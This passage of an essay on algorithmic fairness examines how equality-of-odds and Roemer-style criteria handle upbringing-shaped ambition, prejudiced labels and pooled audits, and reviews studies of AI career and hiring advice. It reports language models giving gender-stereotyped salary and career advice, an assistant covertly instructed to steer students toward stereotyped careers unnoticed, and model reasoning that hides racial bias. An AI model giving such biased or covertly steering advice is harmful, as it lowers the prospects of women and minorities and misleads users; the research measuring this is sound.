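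Kuppler and colleagues make a more general objection to using equality of opportunity to distribute mistakes. Equality of odds lets an algorithm make more mistakes about unsuitable applicants than about suitable ones, as long as the rates are the same in each group. A suitable applicant may deserve the job, but nobody seems to deserve a more accurate assessment than anyone else. This is a good objection to the way Heidari and colleagues describe their aim. It is weaker against the criterion itself, because subtracting *D* makes no difference and equality of odds can be stated without mentioning mistakes. It requires equally suitable applicants to have the same chance of a place, which is the same kind of comparison as Rawls's.

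### Later versions of the translation

Two of the four authors of the 2018 translation, Michele Loi and Hoda Heidari, have since revised it with the philosopher Anders Herlitz. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, replace effort with a "justifier", *J*, which can be anything that justifies unequal results, including need. They also compare average results, not whole distributions:

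E(*U* | *g*, *j*) = E(*U* | *g*′, *j*)

E is the expected (average) value, and *g* and *g*′ are socially salient groups, such as races or religions, so an algorithm that favoured people born on odd dates could still satisfy the principle. When a decision has only two possible results, comparing averages is the same as comparing whole distributions, because the average fixes the distribution. This isn't true of incomes. If the labourers' children all earn €30,000, while half the lawyers' children earn €10,000 and half earn €50,000, the two groups would count as having equal chances.

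In one of Loi and colleagues' examples, a city gives cash to families to keep children in school. The children who should get it are those who would otherwise leave early, so *J* is the true label and the principle requires equality of odds. In another example, a company tells amateur drivers whether it is safe for them to race. Loi and colleagues assume, for illustration, that drivers the company clears have a strong claim to survive and those it warns against racing do not. *J* is then the company's recommendation, and the principle requires that drivers who get the same recommendation be equally likely to survive, whatever their group. COMPAS met a similar requirement, since defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

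The revised principle covers more cases than the original, but it has less to do with Rawls. Talent and ambition play no role in the school example. The principle also applies only to procedures that aim at a result we can identify beforehand as just, such as giving the cash to exactly the right children. Rawls hoped for pure procedural justice, which has no independent standard for a just result. Loi and colleagues do not claim that satisfying their principle is enough for fairness, and they accept that the conditions under which it yields equality of odds may rarely hold in practice.

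Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, had already built a step-by-step procedure on the new principle, which developers can use to get from a moral assessment of a particular case to a statistical criterion. Others have questioned whether meeting any such criterion can amount to Rawlsian justice. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) points out that Rawls ranks the basic liberties above fair opportunity, so a statistically fair hiring algorithm could still be unjust if it violated applicants' freedom of speech or association.

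Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) that the usual way of matching fairness criteria to theories of justice is too simplistic, because most such theories concern what individuals should get, whereas the criteria compare groups. They propose first deciding on the ideal distribution among individuals and then, since no real system achieves it, using group criteria to check whether the departures from it fall unfairly on some groups. On this view, equality of odds is a way of detecting one kind of unfairness, not a mathematical statement of Rawls's principle. This is a considerable retreat from the 2018 paper, which Loi also co-wrote.

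The original translation is still in use. *Interpreting Parity Measures*, a university course text, presents it as "only one possible attempt" to connect the criteria with theories of justice. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites it as the moral framework for Hardt's equal true positive rates, although the 2018 proof concerns equality of odds, a stronger requirement.

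*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives Hardt's measure from a comparison of how much each group benefits, which gives the measure a firmer basis. Among people whose true label is 1, the gap between two groups' average benefits equals the gap in their true positive rates multiplied by how much selection benefits such a person. Suppose a traineeship is worth £10,000 to a suitable applicant, and the true positive rates are 90% and 70%. Suitable members of the less favoured group are then £2,000 worse off on average. If the traineeship were worth nothing to them, the unequal rates would not make them worse off.

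*Measuring the right thing* (2025) starts from Rawls's two principles but, instead of using the formula, chooses between criteria by their effect on the worse-off group, much as Buijsman does for loans. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) objects that computer scientists usually define effort as what a person would still have to do to get a better decision, and proposes counting the effort people have already made.

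*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) uses the definition of effort that this proposal rejects. It calculates the least effort each rejected applicant would need to gain a lender's approval, and requires the average to be the same in each group. If rejected women would have to raise their incomes by £6,000 on average and rejected men by £3,000, the lender fails the test. Rawls's formula compares the prospects of people who make the same effort, whereas this test compares the effort people would need to get the same result. It leaves out ambition in Rawls's sense because it doesn't measure how willing applicants are to make that effort.

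## When the formula treats stunted ambition as a person's own choice

The Rawlsian version of the formula compares people who make the same effort, so it is a fair test only if upbringing has not distorted how much effort they make. Heidari and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, requiring that effort be "inherent to individuals" and unaffected by their circumstances or the algorithm. Arneson's objection starts from the opposite claim, that prejudice in upbringing can lower how hard people are willing to try. Because the formula assumes that such stunted ambition doesn't exist, it counts any effect of upbringing on effort as part of the person's own effort.

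The mathematics is also less strict than the assumption. Heidari and colleagues let a programmer calculate what people merit only from their true label and features they are accountable for, such as education, so sex may not be an input. But if teachers discourage girls from staying at school, sex still affects the result through years of education.

### How upbringing gets into the data

An employer's data usually cover only the people who applied. In the society where girls learn that law is no career for a lady, 320 of 400 talented men apply to the law firms, but only 80 of 400 talented women do. Suppose all the applicants would do the job well, and an algorithm hires half of the applicants of each sex. The true positive rate is 50% for both sexes, and there are no unsuitable applicants to hire by mistake, so the algorithm satisfies equality of odds.

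It also satisfies statistical parity, even though a talented man is four times as likely as a talented woman to become a lawyer. The other 320 women never applied, so the firms have no record of them.

Upbringing also affects the features used to measure effort. In Heidari and colleagues' salary example, education and experience determine what each person merits. Suppose the merited salary is £30,000 plus £2,000 for each year of study after school. A woman whose family thought long study was wasted on girls stopped after three years and merits £36,000. Her equally talented brother studied for seven years and merits £44,000. If the algorithm sets their salaries at these amounts, each has an advantage of zero, so their pay is fair under the formula. Hours of work are no better a measure of effort, because childcare limits the hours of some employees who are as keen as their colleagues.

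In *Equality of Opportunity* (2013), the economists John Roemer and Alain Trannoy describe this danger in their own field. They discuss a rival theory that asks analysts to list the traits for which people are responsible, and they worry that analysts will simply list the effort they can observe. That would hold people responsible for choices that circumstances have heavily influenced. Computer scientists face the same temptation, since employers usually already have records of people's years of study and experience.

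People's goals can affect the label itself. Suppose a firm wants to predict which of its young lawyers would accept a place on the partnership track and stay for five years. Among 100 equally able lawyers of each sex, 60 men and 30 women would do so, because many of the women grew up expecting to put a husband's career first. An algorithm that picked exactly these 90 people would make no mistakes, so it would satisfy equality of odds. The label is accurate, and no bigot influenced how it was recorded. But the formula treats the other 70 women as not meriting a place, without distinguishing those who learned not to want one from those who never did.

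Stated goals can also change quickly. *Gender Differences in AI Literacy Workshop Outcomes and Deepfake Engagement* (2026) compared pupils' answers before and after a workshop about AI. Girls' interest in careers in AI and in computer science rose by about half a standard deviation, while boys' interest did not change significantly. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and enthusiasm at the end of a workshop may fade. Still, a measure of ambition based on the girls' earlier answers would have reflected what they had come across so far as much as what they were like.

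### Roemer's remedy

Roemer accepts that circumstances affect effort and proposes to measure effort differently. He and Trannoy distinguish the level of a person's effort, such as years of schooling, from its degree, which is the person's rank among people in the same circumstances. They call each set of such people a type. If *G*ₜ(*e*) is the share of type *t* who make effort *e* or less, a person's degree of effort is π = *G*ₜ(*e*). The condition for equality of opportunity then becomes:

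*F*(*u* | *c*, π) = *F*(*u* | *c*′, π), for all circumstances *c* and *c*′ and every rank π.

Roemer argues that nobody chooses their type, so nobody is responsible for how much effort people of that type typically make. In his essay for Boston Review, he applies this to smoking. Suppose the median white female professor aged 60 has smoked for eight years, and the median Black male steelworker of the same age has smoked for thirty. Roemer considers them equally responsible, because half the people in each group smoked less than they did. If society pays all the professor's costs when she gets lung cancer, it should pay all of his too. If every steelworker in the group had smoked for thirty years, Roemer would say that they effectively had no opportunity to do otherwise.

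Roemer also describes a child who grows up in a poor family without books and comes to see little value in education. As an adult, this person earns little and still identifies with his low regard for education. Roemer thinks society owes him compensation. Ronald Dworkin, as Roemer reads him, would hold the person responsible for this preference because he identifies with it. The case is very close to Arneson's, except that poverty rather than prejudice has lowered the child's ambition.

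Heidari and colleagues use four job applicants to illustrate how Rawls's rule differs from Roemer's, treating years of education as effort and sex as circumstance.

| Applicant | Years of education | Rank within own sex | Same prospects under Rawls's rule | Same prospects under Roemer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1st | Bob | Ben |
| Anna | 3 | 2nd | Nobody here | Bob |
| Ben | 7 | 1st | Nobody here | Alice |
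| Bob | 5 | 2nd | Alice | Anna |

Rawls's rule protects Alice from an employer who would prefer Bob because he is a man. Roemer's rule gives her the same prospects as Ben, who has studied two years longer. It may also give Bob a worse post than Alice, even though they have studied for the same length of time.

### Does ranking solve the problem?

Ranking does remove differences between the groups' average effort. Each woman in the example has two fewer years of education than the man of the same rank. That gap no longer counts against her, whatever caused it. If a reform gave both women two more years, the ranks and the comparisons would stay the same.

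But Heidari and colleagues rank people among the applicants of their sex, and stunted ambition affects who applies. Suppose one could rank the talented people in the law example by ambition. The rule pairs the 40th most ambitious woman with the 160th most ambitious man, because she is in the middle of the 80 female applicants and he is in the middle of the 320 male applicants. Among all 400 talented people of each sex, she is in the top tenth and he is in the top two fifths. The firms hire half of the applicants of each sex, so they have no reason to change anything if people are ranked only among applicants.

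Ranking everyone, including those who never applied, would reveal the problem, but no selection rule could then solve it. Giving the 200 posts to the top quarter of each sex would need 100 women to become lawyers, but only 80 want to.

The correction can also disappear when programmers apply Roemer's idea to yes-or-no predictions. From his condition, Heidari and colleagues derive predictive value parity, which requires people with the same prediction to be equally likely to have a true label of 1, whatever their group. They treat the prediction as the measure of effort and reason that two possible predictions make only two ranks. Suppose an algorithm predicts success for 80% of men and 20% of women. If each group lines up in order of prediction, the man in the middle is predicted to succeed and the woman in the middle is predicted to fail. Roemer's original idea was to compare these two people,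 but predictive value parity compares her with the bottom fifth of the men, so the difference between the groups counts against her again.

Any ranking depends on which circumstances define a type. Roemer leaves that choice to each society and expects the United States to list fewer circumstances than Sweden. He calls his proposal political rather than metaphysical because it does not try to settle what people can really control. This makes the proposal usable, but awkward for anyone worried about stunted ambition. A society that brings girls up to think law unladylike may also believe that women naturally want less, and would then probably see no reason to list sex as a circumstance.

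The formula counts anything not on its list of circumstances as effort. Roemer and Trannoy acknowledge this when they compare men's incomes in Denmark and Hungary using parental education as the only circumstance. Many other circumstances also affect incomes, so they regard the inequality of opportunity they find as a lower bound.

Leaving a circumstance off the list can be a serious injustice to an individual. Perhaps the 80 women who wanted to be lawyers had parents who contradicted what the teachers said. If sex is the only circumstance listed, a woman whose parents agreed with the teachers will rank below them, and under the rule her lower rank counts as her own doing. Arneson's objection therefore applies again within each group.

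Adding parents' attitudes to the list of circumstances would help her, but as the list grows, the rule approaches equality of outcome. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's parents went to university and that Anna's and Ben's did not. Sorting by both sex and parents' education puts each of the four applicants in a separate type. Everyone is then first in their type, so under the rule all four must have the same prospects, however long they studied.

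Roemer expects the list of circumstances to grow as science advances. With a test for an inborn tendency to nicotine addiction, for example, part of what now looks like a choice to smoke would count as a circumstance. He also says that if people's actions always had causes beyond their control, equality of outcome would be an appealing ideal. An employer would run into trouble long before that point, because a longer list leaves fewer applicants who share the same circumstances, and a person's rank among four or five applicants indicates very little.

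**Fair and unfair influences.** Roemer's rule ranks people within their type, so it corrects for differences between types whatever their cause. In a society without prejudice, women might study law for fewer years than men because more of them prefer medicine. Arneson does not object to this, but if sex were on the list of circumstances, Roemer's rule would treat the median woman's legal education as equal to the median man's. If religion were on the list, the rule would also correct for the influence of a community that teaches its children to prefer modest careers.

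This is not a flaw if every unchosen disadvantage is unfair. Tom, the working-class pupil who assumes that university is not for people like him, would benefit from the rule even though nobody has been prejudiced against him. But someone who objects only to prejudice, or only to influences that lower a person's standing as a citizen, would want a smaller correction. Suppose Alice lost one year of education to prejudice and the other to her own preferences. On that view, she should be compared with a man who has six years, rather than with Bob or Ben, but no employer has the data to tell how much of her lost education is due to each cause.

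If the post is in surgery and the last two years of training teach people to operate, Ben is better qualified than Alice. Giving them the same prospects violates formal equality of opportunity, which requires selection by qualification, and therefore the inclusive reading of Rawls's principle. The rank rule would in effect give Alice extra points, which Taylor would forbid in all but exceptional cases.

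Roemer's examples mostly avoid this conflict because they do not involve distributing jobs. His essay proposes using taxes and transfers to equalise the incomes of people with the same educational rank within different types. In a health example, he and Trannoy imagine a population that is 75% rich and 25% poor, where both classes get cancer but only the poor get tuberculosis. The health service may vary its spending by disease but not by the patient's class or habits. Roemer and Trannoy look for the spending plan that does most for whichever class is worse off at each rank of healthy living.

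Roemer and Trannoy's plan would spend $13,027 on each case of tuberculosis and $686 on each case of cancer. A plan that maximised average life expectancy would spend $10,571 on each tuberculosis case and $1,915 on each cancer case. Under Roemer and Trannoy's plan, life expectancy differs by less than a year between rich and poor people of the same rank, and doctors don't have to ask which class a patient belongs to.

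The equivalent for careers would be to spend more on the kinds of schooling and training that disadvantaged groups most need, and then let employers choose on merit. This seems the best use of Roemer's idea, but it adds no new rule to the hiring algorithm. Compensating people through taxes also has limits. If a woman's upbringing kept her out of law, extra income doesn't give her the "realization of self" that Rawls thought people find in skilled work.

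### Algorithms that shape what people want

Heidari and colleagues' assumption also requires that the algorithm not change people's effort. This may be roughly true of software that scores job applications, at least until applicants learn how it works. It is less plausible for software that advises students on careers or selects who sees a job advertisement, because these systems affect people who are still deciding what to aim for.

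Advertising can influence who applies even when the advertiser does not discriminate. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) cites a finding by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker that Facebook showed neutrally worded advertisements for science and technology careers disproportionately to men. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to correct such imbalances in housing advertisements. It later voluntarily extended the correction to advertisements for jobs and credit.

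*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the correction works. Meta compares each group's share of an advertisement's appearances with that group's share of all advertising shown to the eligible audience. If men and women each see half of all advertising shown to that audience, but men receive only 40% of an advertisement's appearances, the imbalance is 10%. The settlement requires the imbalance between the sexes to stay below 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements that appear at least 1,000 times.

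Imana and colleagues ran pairs of campaigns that were identical except for the correction. The correction reduced the imbalance, but the corrected campaigns reached fewer people for the same money. They also point out that the target counts how many times the advertisement is shown, not how many people see it. A platform could meet it by showing the advertisement to the same women repeatedly, or by showing it to fewer men. The experiment measured who saw an opportunity, not whether anyone's ambitions changed. But Meta's comparison has an advantage over tests of hiring algorithms because its eligible audience includes people who never apply.

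Chatbots can influence ambition more directly. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked language models for advice on negotiating a job offer, changing the candidate's sex but not the qualifications. In their main experiment, they sent 80,000 queries to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Only the first name and pronouns indicated the candidate's sex. Each model recommended a salary and ranked 25 other negotiable terms.

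All four models recommended higher salaries for men, with average gaps ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Women had 2.32 times the odds men had of getting a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work, and 2.26 times the odds for parental leave. For men, the models gave more weight to company shares, relocation help and severance pay. Born and colleagues also asked 500 American adults which terms they associated with breadwinners and which with caregivers. The models' differences followed these stereotypes closely. The more a term suggested caregiving, the less the models recommended it to men relative to women (a correlation of −0.71).

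Born and colleagues argue that an average preference among women for flexible hours would not justify the models' responses, because the candidates had said nothing about their families or wishes and the models were applying a group average to individuals. They add that workplaces and expectations about childcare help to form such preferences. If the way others have treated some women has stunted their ambition, a chatbot that accurately predicts their wishes will encourage other women to want less too.

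The study covered only particular versions of the models, a few American professions, and names that Americans associate with white people. Most importantly, no real candidate read the advice, so we can't tell from the study whether women who did would ask for less.

*Where Should I Study?* (2025) has the same limit. It found that Llama and Gemma models tended to recommend engineering degrees to men and social policy to women and transgender users. The models still suggested social policy to many women and transgender users when the prompt emphasised a strong background in engineering, so a lack of information about the person does not fully explain the pattern.

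*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether biased advice affects what people write. In the study, 123 students wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate. Only the graduate's name and pronouns varied in the biography they were given. Some students had no AI, some used a Llama 3.3 70B assistant with neutral instructions, and others used the same model with hidden instructions to suggest stereotypical careers.

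Hossain and colleagues classed an occupation as stereotypical for one sex if more than 60% of American workers in it were of that sex. With the biased assistant, 71% of students chose a career stereotypical for the graduate's sex, compared with 45% without AI and 39% with the neutral assistant. Most of the change was in plans for women. Students using the biased assistant recommended a typically female occupation to 70% of the women, while those using the neutral one did so for 15%. None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual in its suggestions.

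The experiment is evidence that an assistant can alter the careers people propose for others, which matters because teachers and parents give career advice too. It is weaker evidence about the students' own ambitions, which it did not measure. The researchers made the assistant biased on purpose, and some students may have accepted its suggestions just to finish the task. Since 89 of the 123 participants were men, Hossain and colleagues did not analyse whether women and men responded differently.

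A randomised trial by Serena Soh and colleagues measured people's own career plans. Participants spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking to a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions in a written survey. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) report in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* that in the larger of its two studies, which 224 people completed, those who talked to the agent became slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. A month later, they were also exploring a wider range of careers.

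Nepal and colleagues then examined 17,930 turns of conversation from both studies. The people whom the agent pressed most often to decide finished with the most doubt, but this is a correlation, and the agent may have pressed hesitant people more. The trial shows that a chatbot can change career aims, but it compared conversation with writing and did not compare the effects on women and men. The change was not obviously harmful, since doubt might be good for someone whose upbringing had taught her to settle for too little.

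People also seem willing to act on what chatbots tell them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues ran a trial with 2,302 people in Britain (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, though some may have planned to do so anyway.

Together with Born and colleagues' results, this makes it likely that chatbots are lowering some women's aims, but none of these studies followed people who received unequal advice to see whether their ambitions became unequal too. *AI and Study Choice*, a German trial due to run until November 2027, may come closer. It uses a chatbot to interview high-school students about their plans and to give randomly chosen students information about their options.

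If biased advice does lower ambition, it can make an unfair selection algorithm appear fair. Suppose 100 men and 100 women, all equally suitable, want a post, and an algorithm selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. This violates equality of odds. Now suppose a chatbot persuades 20 of the women whom the algorithm would have rejected to look for part-time work instead. The algorithm still selects 40 women, but now from a pool of 80, so it selects 50% of each group and satisfies equality of odds. The gap between 50% and 40% would reappear if the 20 women who gave up were counted, but the employer has no record that they ever wanted the job.

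## When the formula accepts biased selection

Prejudice can also enter after people's ambitions have formed, when selectors make or record their choices. Equality of odds compares applicants with the same recorded label, so a bigot who records the labels can decide who counts as meriting a post. Even if the labels are accurate, an auditor who combines the results of several prejudiced selectors may find equal totals, as in the society of two hostile groups.

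### A biased label

In a constructed example, a company employs 100 people from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, 60 people could do a more senior job well. Managers rate every employee as good or not good. They rate all 60 capable members of A as good, but out of prejudice they give that rating to only 30 of the 60 capable members of B. They don't rate any incapable person as good. The company then trains an algorithm on the ratings to choose people for promotion, and the algorithm predicts the ratings perfectly.

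| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable workers | 60 | 60 |
| Workers the managers rate as good | 60 | 30 |
| Workers the algorithm selects | 60 | 30 |
| True positive rate, judged by the ratings | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, judged by the ratings | 0% | 0% |
| Share of capable workers selected | 100% | 50% |

The algorithm satisfies equality of odds exactly, yet a capable member of B has half the chance of a capable member of A.

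A perfect predictor always satisfies the formula, whatever the label. If the label stands for merit and the prediction always equals the label, everyone's advantage in the model of Heidari and colleagues is *Ŷ* − *Y* = 0, which leaves no benefit or harm to distribute unfairly. The 30 capable members of B whom the managers marked down count as meriting no promotion, and they get none. *FairBalance* (2021) treats the fact that a perfect predictor passes as an attraction, because making an algorithm more accurate then also makes it fairer, but it assumes that the labels are fair.

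Equality of odds would also rule out a fair algorithm. Suppose a second algorithm selects all 60 capable workers in each group. Judged by the managers' ratings, it makes no mistakes about A. In B, it selects 30 of the 70 people they rated as not good, so its false positive rate is 43% in B and 0% in A. An auditor who had only the ratings would conclude that this algorithm favours B.

Hardt's weaker measure, which requires only equal true positive rates, permits both algorithms. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that under certain conditions this measure can correct the bias, whereas equality of odds cannot. Suppose nothing in the company's records distinguishes the capable members of B whom the managers recognised from those they marked down. An algorithm must then treat all 60 alike. If it is designed only to match the ratings, it does equally well by selecting them all or rejecting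 them all, and with slightly more prejudice in the ratings it would do better by rejecting them. This would be statistical discrimination based on a false average. But the algorithm selects every well-rated member of A, so equal true positive rates require it to select every well-rated member of B too, which it can do only by selecting all 60.

The correction works because the managers' prejudice cannot be predicted from the other data. If they marked down members of B with foreign degrees, and the records list degrees, an algorithm can learn the prejudice precisely. That algorithm then becomes the perfect predictor in the table, which also satisfies Hardt's measure.

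Statistical parity does detect the problem here, because the algorithm promotes 60% of A and 30% of B. But the algorithm would violate statistical parity in the same way if the managers were fair and only 30 members of B were capable.

Real labels can be wrong in similar ways. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an American healthcare algorithm that used patients' past medical costs to predict who needed extra care. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The paper also cites Amazon's early résumé screener, which downgraded applicants from women's colleges, partly because the company had trained it on a mostly male workforce.

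### Opposite biases at different employers

Accurate labels would not help an auditor who looked only at combined figures. In another hypothetical example, two employers each receive 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B, and 60 applicants in each group are suitable. One employer's algorithm favours A, and the other's favours B.

| | Employer 1 | Employer 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
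| Suitable members of A selected | 54 of 60 (90%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |
| Suitable members of B selected | 18 of 60 (30%) | 54 of 60 (90%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |
| Unsuitable members of A selected | 8 of 40 (20%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Unsuitable members of B selected | 0 of 40 (0%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The combined figures satisfy equality of odds. They also satisfy statistical parity, since 40% of applications from each group succeed. But separate audits would show that at Employer 1, a suitable member of B is a third as likely to be hired as a suitable member of A. Employer 1 also hires eight unsuitable members of A while turning away 42 suitable members of B.

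Companies that sell hiring software to many employers have published combined figures of this kind. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used software from pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model was therefore trained, roughly, to identify applicants who resembled the employer's current staff, which could carry over any prejudice in the employer's earlier hiring.

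Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb American regulators use, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests adverse impact. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 90%, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. They found it against Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions. If the software had recommended every group at the highest group's rate in those positions, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

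The data show how a vendor's overall figures can pass the four-fifths rule while many individual positions fail it. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Their data are not a pure case of cancellation, because the combined figures already lean slightly against Black applicants and hardly any positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. The data also don't prove prejudice, because the rule compares selection rates without considering who was suitable, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of suitability. They also knew the race of only about 40% of applicants.

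They therefore want auditors to test each position. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software, but the official guidance appears to let vendors combine data from several employers. Testing positions separately has drawbacks, since positions with few applicants provide little evidence and some positions will fail by chance. Bommasani and colleagues found that 17.6% of positions seemed to disadvantage Black applicants before they corrected for the number of tests, and 10.6% afterward.

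### Many employers with one system

When employers share a biased system, their biases do not cancel, and the disparity will be clear in their combined figures. But an auditor who checks only whether each employer treats the groups equally can miss suitable people being rejected by every employer. Suppose three firms each select 80% of suitable applicants from both groups, so all three satisfy Hardt's measure. If the firms' mistakes are independent, a suitable person who applies to all three has a 0.8% chance of being rejected by all of them. If the firms use the same algorithm, the chance is 20%, because they all reject the same people.

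Computer scientists call this situation algorithmic monoculture. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one company used. Different models also tended to reject the same people, partly because applicants' game results remained on file for 330 days. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. An earlier field experiment sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and the rejections matched what independent decisions would produce.

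Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people would have had to apply for about 25 plausible positions, rather than 10, to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below one in a thousand.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture need not leave more people without work. The calculation with three firms assumes that each firm hires everyone above a fixed standard. In practice, a firm that rejects one candidate usually hires another, so if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and their algorithms rank the candidates at random. Each candidate has a one-in-three chance of not being hired, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

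Whether a shared algorithm is more likely than several different ones to exclude an entire group depends on which algorithms are available. If every algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, sharing one would guarantee that a group was left out, while using several might give each group a chance under at least one of them. If no algorithm had such an extreme bias, a shared algorithm could not exclude a whole group, but several different ones could do so by accident. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm determines every result.

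Their argument is convincing about the total number of people without work, but it matters less to a complaint of discrimination, which concerns who those people are and why selectors passed them over. If selectors share a prejudice against B, jobs that members of B would have held go to members of A, even if total employment stays the same.

Jain and colleagues recommend algorithmic pluralism, in which no set of algorithms severely restricts people's opportunities. They draw on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow point through which people must pass to reach many other opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many opportunities and is hard to get around, and legitimate if it is well justified. Using different algorithms does not achieve pluralism if they all select the same people, but a single algorithm could achieve it by giving different people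 a chance each time.

Pluralism addresses monoculture well, but it does little about opposing biases that cancel out. Two employers with opposite prejudices leave each group a way into work, so together they form a less severe bottleneck than one prejudiced system that everybody uses. Jain and colleagues would also object that the prejudice is illegitimate, but they give priority to severity. Under formal equality of opportunity, both employers act wrongly, however many alternatives the applicants have.

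### What the remedies can detect

One remedy is to check whether a test is equally accurate for each group. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* argues that formal equality requires this. Its example is the SAT, an American college entrance test. Expensive preparation raises some pupils' scores, so the same score indicates less potential in a rich pupil than in a poor one. A college that ignored applicants' names and incomes would still favour the rich. It could discover this by comparing pupils' scores with how well they later did in their courses.

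But the comparison needs a trustworthy standard. If the company in the first example checks its algorithm against the managers' ratings, it will find perfect accuracy in both groups. It needs evidence that the managers do not control, such as anonymous work samples or trial promotions for a random selection of people with poor ratings. Such trials could reveal the bias, because 30 of the 70 poorly rated members of B would succeed in the senior job, while none of the 40 poorly rated members of A would.

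**Correcting the labels.** The company could instead try to correct the ratings. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) defines its fairness conditions by the true label, not the recorded one. This is the right standard, but the company has only the recorded labels and must make an assumption about the true ones. The ratings look biased if it assumes that A and B have equal shares of capable workers, but the groups look different if it assumes that the managers are fair. *How to be fair?* (2024) works out which datasets could have come from a fair world through biased labelling. This can rule out some explanations, but the result depends on what one assumes a fair world would look like.

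Correcting only the disfavoured group's labels may not be enough, since managers can also overrate their favourites. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that if an employer overestimates one group's qualifications and then imposes a fairness constraint, the error can shift the cut-off scores for both groups.

**Removing group information.** Heidari and colleagues equate formal equality, for algorithms, with deleting features such as race and sex from the data. This would work surprisingly well in the first example if nothing else in the data revealed people's group. The 120 capable people would then look alike to the algorithm, and because 90 of them have good ratings, it would predict a good rating for each and select them all.

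Real data usually contain other clues to race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some résumés named a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse), and others named a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). This was enough to produce racial bias in language models, and the models' written reasoning did not reveal it. Pymetrics did not ask about race or use names in its games, but its recommendations still differed by race.

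Karvonen and Marks therefore removed the information inside the model. They compared the model's internal activity on text about different groups, found the direction in which it differed, and moved the activity for each new input to the midpoint along that direction. This reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than one. It also lowered some models' scores on a general knowledge test, by up to 3.7%. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it corrects only for groups that someone has thought to look for.

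Removing group information cannot undo discrimination that has already affected people's qualifications. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* describes an investment bank that gives its female bankers fewer responsibilities and smaller portfolios. Years later, an algorithm with no data on sex promotes the most experienced bankers, who are mostly men. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering". A validity test would not detect the discrimination, because by then the men really are more experienced. If the bank has deleted all records of its employees' sex, no auditor can compare the results for men and women.

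Both employers in the second example violate the inclusive reading of Rawls's principle, which adds formal equality of opportunity, because each rejected applicants who were better than some it hired. The managers in the first example also violate it, but only if auditors treat rating people as part of selecting them. If auditors examine the algorithm alone, it will appear to choose on merit, because it promotes the people with the best ratings. The way the bank assigned the female bankers' earlier work would have violated formal equality, but the added requirement does nothing for them by the time of the promotion.

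### Audits of AI hiring

Researchers can test for one kind of violation of formal equality by giving a language model the same résumé under different names. The qualifications are identical, so this method does not depend on anyone's ratings.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each, asking whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, favoured names associated with white people by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6-point gap a field experiment had found among large American employers. None of the models from 2024 onwards significantly favoured white names. Some showed no clear gap, and others favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini,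 from March 2026, showed no clear bias by race or sex.

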